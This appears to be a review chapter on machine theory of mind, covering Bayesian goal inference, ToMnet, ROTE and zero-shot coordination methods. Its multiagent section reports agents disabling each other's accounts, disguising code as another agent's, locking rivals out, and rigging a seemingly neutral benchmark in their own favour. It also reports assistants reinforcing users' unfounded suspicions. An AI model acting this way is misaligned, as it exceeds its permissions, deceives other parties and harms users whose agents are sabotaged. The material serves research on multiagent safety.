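### Judging someone from one side of the story

When a user asks an assistant about a difficult colleague, the assistant has to infer the goals of someone it has never observed, using only the user's account. Google Research's *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants*, published in November 2026, describes a way to test this. The researchers give one simulated character a hidden motive and let it interact with several others. One of these represents the user and afterwards tells the assistant being tested what happened, and the assistant has to work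 out the character's motive. Because the researchers chose the motive, they know the right answer, which they would not with a real colleague.

They can also give the simulated user a personality, such as very confident or insecure, to see how it affects the assistant's judgement. 凤凰网's *AI越聊越懂你，还是越聊越迎合你？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that the team tested twelve language models. The models were clearly more accurate when they saw the events directly than when they relied on the user's account, and a biased account reduced their accuracy further. They sometimes agreed with baseless suspicions and reinforced them. They also tended to need more detail than people to reach the right answer.

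A Bayesian observer would treat a user's account of a colleague's criticism as evidence about the user as well as the colleague. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of colleagues who criticise someone's work mean harm and the rest are trying to help. If the colleague means harm, both level-headed and insecure users complain to the assistant 90% of the time. If the colleague is trying to help, a level-headed user complains 5% of the time and an insecure one 60%. After a complaint, the probability that the colleague means harm is 82% if the user is level-headed but 27% if the user is insecure.

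An assistant that ignores this difference will be too ready to believe the insecure user. It could check the story by asking questions, but this may not correct the error. According to 凤凰网, models tended to stay consistent with what they had already said, which strengthened their first mistake. A simple Bayesian program could make a similar error by treating every repetition as independent evidence. Ten complaints from the insecure user would then raise the probability of harm from 20% to 94%, although the user may only be repeating one misunderstanding. Explicit inference helps here only if the program includes an accurate model of how people tell stories about each other.

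### Treating other agents as peers

Language models increasingly act alongside agents that work for other people. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that current agents cooperate well when they can treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear answer. They have more trouble treating another agent as a peer with its own goals.

In the most relevant experiment, Anthropic asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a program on a shared computer. Each had to use a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They had four hours, and Anthropic repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

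The agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work. All the models tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They disabled the other agents' accounts, disguised their own code as somebody else's, and wrote scripts that kept shutting down competing programs.

An agent that keeps deleting another's work may be hostile, or it may be following an instruction that happens to conflict with the other's. Both explanations predict the first few deletions equally well, so an agent can wrongly infer a hostile goal. If it then retaliates, it gives the others real evidence of hostility, which helps make the wrong guess true. The agents that escaped this cycle recognised that the others also had instructions to follow. They removed their harmful code, explained the conflict in notes to one another, and often asked for a person to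 decide.

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. Anthropic links the older models' behaviour to a recurring failure to consider the other agents' goals. But understanding those goals did not come with restraint, as the Mythos models often locked the others out before negotiating.

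Some of the truces were also less fair than they looked. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which language gave the fastest program and keep that program. The agent working in Rust expected to do well on speed, so it looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but still favour it. The losing agents then gave up the task their own users had set.

In a separate test, an agent had to make decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but it could detect the liar by comparing overlapping reports. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy at choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Anthropic says that every model it tested understands in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but that they lack a disposition to act on this without a prompt. Riemer and colleagues drew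 a similar distinction with much weaker models.

Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on less dramatic conflicts, such as several people's agents sharing a computing budget or placing a group food order. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone, even though the requests allowed for useful compromises. The agents sometimes overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted. In the food orders, requiring agents to read their messages before ordering fixed more failed orders than retrying did, so agents had sometimes already received information about other people's wishes.

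### Whether explicit inference still helps

Part of the original case for explicit inference has weakened. When language models could barely infer which gem a person wanted, adding a separate Bayesian calculation was an obvious improvement. Mythos 5 now infers that a rival has conflicting instructions without being given a list of possible goals, and that flexibility is hard to build into a calculation by hand. A program that considered only "hostile" and "careless" would have misread the other agents even if it applied Bayes' rule correctly.

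However, better models do not automatically make the calculation unnecessary. When Goel and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2, ProAgent's reward in the open kitchen went from 732 to 629 with one group of partners and from 549 to 569 with another. BayesBeliefAgent scored about 1,400 to 1,500 with both groups, whichever model it used. Its higher scores came from a rule that forced it to reconsider when its partner did something unexpected. GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, and a newer one might reconsider without such a rule.

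The most useful experiment would compare the same current model with and without explicit inference, on tasks with real people whose goals the researchers know. Mangalindan and colleagues ran such a comparison, but with only five participants and a small model chosen for speed. Google's evaluation would suit a similar test because a program could estimate how biased the user's account is before judging the colleague. CLIPS also needs a new comparison, with current models in place of GPT-4V.

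Explicit inference has another advantage, even when its guesses are no better than a language model's. In CLIPS, the posterior determines what the assistant does, so an engineer can use it to see why the assistant fetched three forks, or make the assistant ask a question whenever the probability of the most likely goal falls below a threshold. A language model's explanation of its own choice is less reliable because it may have little to do with how the model made that choice. But a threshold works only if the probabilities are accurate. In the robot study, the probabilities came from a language model's assessment of how well a person's moves fitted each goal, and Mangalindan and colleagues leave calibrating them to future work.

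## Predicting partners without inferring their goals

A cook who notices that a partner always carries onions clockwise around the kitchen can stay out of the way without knowing what the partner wants. Much everyday cooperation may rely on such predictions, or on habits that suit almost anyone. If so, a machine could cooperate without the list of goals, the planner and the assumptions about rationality that inverse planning needs. It could also avoid some questions that it cannot settle by observing behaviour, such as whether a person who usually steps left in a corridor is a careful tea drinker or a perverse coffee drinker. Someone who only wants to get past needs to know only which way the person usually steps.

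### Learning to predict from examples

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built a neural network called ToMnet that learns to predict agents by observing many of them, without being given a planner or the Boltzmann rule. Its *character net* condenses recordings of an agent's behavior in earlier episodes into a short list of numbers. The *mental state net* does the same for the agent's behavior so far in the current episode. The *prediction net* combines both lists with the current scene to estimate the agent's next action, which object it will eventually take, and where it will spend its time.

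Training adjusts all three parts together. The network learns a prior over how agents in general behave and how to update it after a few observations of a new individual.

In one experiment, each agent preferred one of four coloured objects on a small grid and planned a perfect route to it. Before seeing a new agent do anything, ToMnet already predicted sensible behaviour, such as taking the only object within reach. Its predictions improved with more observations. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that the character net produced similar numbers for agents with the same favourite object, even when they had trained the network only to predict the next action. ToMnet had in effect learned to infer goals because doing so improved its predictions.

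ToMnet also learned to predict some behaviour that resulted from false beliefs. In another experiment, the objects sometimes swapped places while the agent was too far away to see. ToMnet's input showed the whole grid, but it predicted that the agent would head back to where it had last seen its favourite object, even when ToMnet's training had included no swaps.

These results came from grid worlds, with test agents of the same kinds as those in the training data. When Rabinowitz and colleagues tested a network on a different kind of agent, it predicted less well. To make ToMnet output an agent's beliefs directly, they had to train it on the agents' own records of those beliefs, which would be hard to get from people. ToMnet also only observed agents and didn't work with them, though *ToMCAT* (2025) has since adapted the design for agents in teams.

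In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used learned predictions to train a partner. Many game-playing programs learn by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. This works well in competitive games, where an opponent's unexpected mistake can only help the agent, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players. In one small example from the paper, an agent makes a choice that could earn the pair 8 points, but its partner then takes a wrong turn and they get 1 point, the worst possible result.

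Carroll and colleagues built the version of Overcooked that most later studies use. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, trained a network to imitate the players, and then used reinforcement learning to train an agent with this imitator as its partner. Sixty people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the agent trained with the imitator scored higher than agents trained only with copies of themselves or with one another. In the other two, it scored about as high as the best of those agents.

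In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, agents trained through self-play acted as if everyone would go around in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. The agent that had practised with the imitator sometimes led and sometimes followed.

The imitator was a crude model of a person. It could get stuck walking into the other player, so the researchers made it move at random after three steps in the same place. It played badly in two of the kitchens and could not adapt to its partner as people do. Reinforcement learning was less affected by these faults than planning was. A planner that relied on the imitator got stuck in loops when its partner was a second imitator, trained on the other half of the recordings. Laidlaw and colleagues' imitation models later had a similar weakness in Minecraft.

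### Writing the partner's script as code

People often treat others as following a script, as when a barista asks about milk. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into an algorithm called ROTE. A language model reads a short record of what an agent has done and writes about 30 small Python programs that might produce the same behaviour. Each program predicts one action in every situation. ROTE gives that action a high probability and shares the rest among the other actions, to allow for mistakes. It then weights the programs by Bayes' rule, using the probability the language model assigned to each program's text as the prior. To predict the next action, it runs the programs and combines their predictions by weight.

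This helps with the person in the corridor who took six steps left and five steps right. Pacing was not on the observer's list of goals, but a program can describe it easily. Suppose the steps strictly alternated, and that the language model wrote one program that walks to the tea urn and another that alternates between left and right. Suppose also that ROTE initially gives the alternating program a probability of only 1 in 1,000, and that each program gives the step it predicts a probability of 0.9 (these figures are invented). The alternating program predicts all eleven steps correctly and the other predicts six, so the evidence favours alternation by 9⁵, or about 59,000 to 1. ROTE now gives the alternating program a probability of 98%, and it predicts that the next step will be to the right without inferring why the person is pacing.

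Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on three kinds of behaviour. In a grid world with coloured blocks, some agents followed one of ten handwritten scripts, such as patrolling the walls or carrying green blocks to a corner. Ten people also acted out the same scripts in their own way. In a household simulator, a language model controlled a robot doing chores such as tidying toys. The table compares ROTE with AutoToM, which combines a language model with inverse planning, and with a language model that guesses the next action directly. It shows each method's best score across three small language models.

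| What the method predicts | ROTE | AutoToM | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next ten actions of scripted agents | 52% | 20% | 34% |
| Next ten actions of people | 33% | 16% | 18% |
| Next tool the household robot uses | 54% | 5% | 33% |

ROTE also beat a network trained on 900 recordings of the scripted agents, and its reported gains over other methods were as high as 50%. When a scripted agent was moved to a new grid after 20 steps, ROTE kept its existing programs and still predicted better than the other methods. Its first prediction takes longer than a simple guess. After that it only has to run the code, so long forecasts take far less computing than with methods that call a language model at every step.

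The comparison with AutoToM is weaker evidence against inverse planning than it looks. AutoToM scored zero with two of the three language models. Since guessing at random among the six grid-world actions would be right 17% of the time, it probably produced no usable answers with those two. These were small models, with 8 to 16 billion parameters, and AutoToM may need a better one because it depends on a language model to propose beliefs and goals.

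The tests with people also suited ROTE, because the researchers had asked the players to follow scripts. Another 25 people tried to predict what the players would do, and ROTE was about as accurate as they were at predicting the next action. It did better than they did on routines such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", but worse when the player was pursuing a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. In the household simulator, forcing ROTE to write rigid scripts made it much less accurate, and Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit such settings better.

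ROTE's household task was also fairly easy. It had to predict which of 19 tools, such as "pick" or "explore", the robot would use next, without naming the object. One published program chooses "explore" whenever that tool is available, which gives a helper no information about the robot's goal. Other programs can contain a goal. The script for pairing blue blocks, for instance, searches for the shortest path to a blue block, so an accurate copy would include both a goal and a planner.

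All these tests measured prediction, and no agent used ROTE's forecasts to work with a partner. Riemer and colleagues found with language models that an agent can predict its partner almost perfectly and still respond badly.

### Practising with many partners

Another approach is to train an agent with so many partners that it can play well with a new person without modelling them. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) did this in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, using a method called *Fictitious Co-Play*. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that each could settle on its own habits, such as which side to pass on. They saved a copy of each agent at the start, middle and end of its training to get beginners, average players and experts. They then trained a new agent to play well with all 96 copies.

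Practising with beginners was essential. When the new agent practised only with experts, the pair's average with an imitated human fell from 10.6 soups per game to 4.7. In a study with 114 people, the agent from the full method scored higher than one trained with an imitated human, and people preferred it as a partner. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead trains partners to have different habits. In a study with 25 people, its agent was the only one of four to beat the average score that people got with an expert human partner in the ring-shaped kitchen.

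These results raise the possibility that Carroll and colleagues' agent did well because its clumsy partner kept putting it in unfamiliar situations, and not because the partner resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation unlikely, but Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found evidence for it in *OvercookedV2*. They paired agents that had trained separately, saved the situations that arose, and then let each agent practise with a copy of itself, starting from those situations. No agent ever trained with a different partner.

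This alone removed much of the difficulty of playing with a stranger. In the kitchen where each cook depends on the other, the gap between agents' scores with a copy of themselves and their lower scores with a stranger shrank from 61 points to 8. In the ring-shaped kitchen it fell from 118 to 71, so unfamiliar situations explained only part of the difficulty there. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked is a poor test of coordination. An agent can score highly with new partners because it recovers well from surprises, even if it does not understand those partners. The same caution applies to high scores from methods that infer a partner's task, several of which researchers have tested in the same kitchens.

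### Practising in many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had also suggested training a single agent on many layouts. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. *Zero-shot coordination* means working well with a partner never met in training. Their agent practised only with a copy of itself, but in kitchens that a program generated at random from about 10¹⁷ possibilities.

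They illustrate the reasoning with a game in which two players must step onto different green squares. If the squares never move, an agent can memorise a route such as "always go up", which fails with a partner who has memorised the same route. Practising with varied partners teaches the agent to go down when its partner goes up, but this response also fails if the squares move. If the squares change position every game, no memorised route works, and the agent has to respond to where its partner is going.

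In 100 new kitchens, agents trained on a single kitchen, including those from Fictitious Co-Play, scored zero, while the agent trained on many kitchens could still cook. Eighty people then played with the agents in two kitchens that the many-kitchen agent had never seen. It scored higher than the Fictitious Co-Play agent but lower than E3T, the strongest single-kitchen method, which learns to predict its partner's actions. Both of those agents had trained in the two kitchens. People still rated the many-kitchen agent as the best partner, and it bumped into them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it scored lower than E3T partly because it adapted to people even when their strategies were poor.

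Getting out of people's way is a useful general habit, but habits can't solve some problems. Suppose two strangers must pick the same card out of five colored cards without talking. Varied training can stop an agent from always picking the green card, but it gives the agent no reason to pick any other card. People would look at a card and check whether the other person is looking at it too.

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces MATE, a method that gives artificial agents a similar ability. Each agent's network maps which parts of the scene it is attending to, and the agent's partner receives this map one step later. During training, colours and positions look different to each agent, so the agents cannot agree on "green" or "left". Training also rewards each agent for attending to the objects its partner will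 attend to next.

In the card game, agents had seven steps to look before choosing. MATE agents that had trained separately picked the same card 82% of the time, compared with about 20%, or chance, for agents trained with the other methods. Removing the shared maps, the shuffled colours or the focus on objects reduced MATE to chance. In a game where two agents must collect apples together, MATE scored 0.446 with unfamiliar partners, against 0.229 for ordinary self-play. In a kitchen where only one cook could see the recipe, MATE scored 132, but its advantage is uncertain because the best other method scored 125 with a margin of error of 14.

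MATE comes close to inferring a goal, since a map of what an agent attends to is good evidence of which card it is about to choose. It needs a program that picks out the relevant objects during training and a partner that sends a map. In these tests, all partners had trained with MATE. People do not send attention maps, and the researchers have not tested whether following a person's gaze would work instead.

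### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs beforehand | When it does most of the computing | Where it still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning | A model of what actions do, and possible goals | While watching, for every goal it considers | Any layout its planner can handle |
| ToMnet | Recordings of many agents | In training | New layouts, with familiar kinds of agent |
| Practice with an imitated person | Recorded games in each kitchen | In training, again for each kitchen | The same kitchen |
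| ROTE | A language model and a short recording of the agent | When it first writes the programs | New layouts where the same script applies |
| Fictitious Co-Play | A simulator and a reward function | In training, with a new set of partners for each kitchen | New partners in the same kitchen |
| Practice in many kitchens | A generator of kitchens and a reward function | In training (3 billion steps) | New partners in new kitchens of a similar kind |
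| MATE | A simulator, a reward function and a way to pick out objects | In training | New partners that share their attention |

Inverse planning needs the least data about behaviour, but someone has to describe the world and the possible goals. Methods trained in advance can respond almost instantly, which matters in a busy kitchen. But what they learn may not carry over to a different task, while a planner needs only a new description of the world. ROTE falls in between, because it can learn a routine from a short recording but has trouble when the agent stops following one.

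### Helping someone who is failing

The methods differ most when a partner makes a mistake. In the gem maze, for example, the agent is about to use its only key on the wrong door. A program that has learned the agent's habits may correctly predict that the agent will open that door. But if a helper uses this prediction to take the next step for the agent, the helper will waste the key itself. To recognize the mistake, the helper has to infer which gem the agent wants, as SIPS did.

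ToMnet's internal numbers might supply the same information, since they reflect an agent's favourite object, but somebody would have to work out what the numbers stand for. The agents in that experiment were also perfect planners, so nobody knows how well ToMnet would recognise the goal of an agent that was doing its task badly.

Agents that practise with varied partners can compensate for a partner's failures without inferring its goal. Strouse and colleagues' agent averaged 8.6 soups per game even with an untrained, nearly useless partner. It could do this because its designers had specified what counts as success. Everyone in the game earns points for soup, so the agent can finish what its partner leaves undone without working out what the partner wants.

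This fails when the partner wants something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, in which a player dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent still adds onions to the pot, which makes a mixed soup worth nothing. Its practice partners had varied in skill, but all of them had been trying to maximise the score. It therefore treats the player's preference for tomatoes as a lack of skill at making onion soup.

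Designers could add partners with different tastes to the agent's training. The agent would then have to work out each new partner's taste from that partner's first few moves. It might do this inside a neural network, without Bayes' rule or an explicit list of goals, but it would still be inferring a goal.
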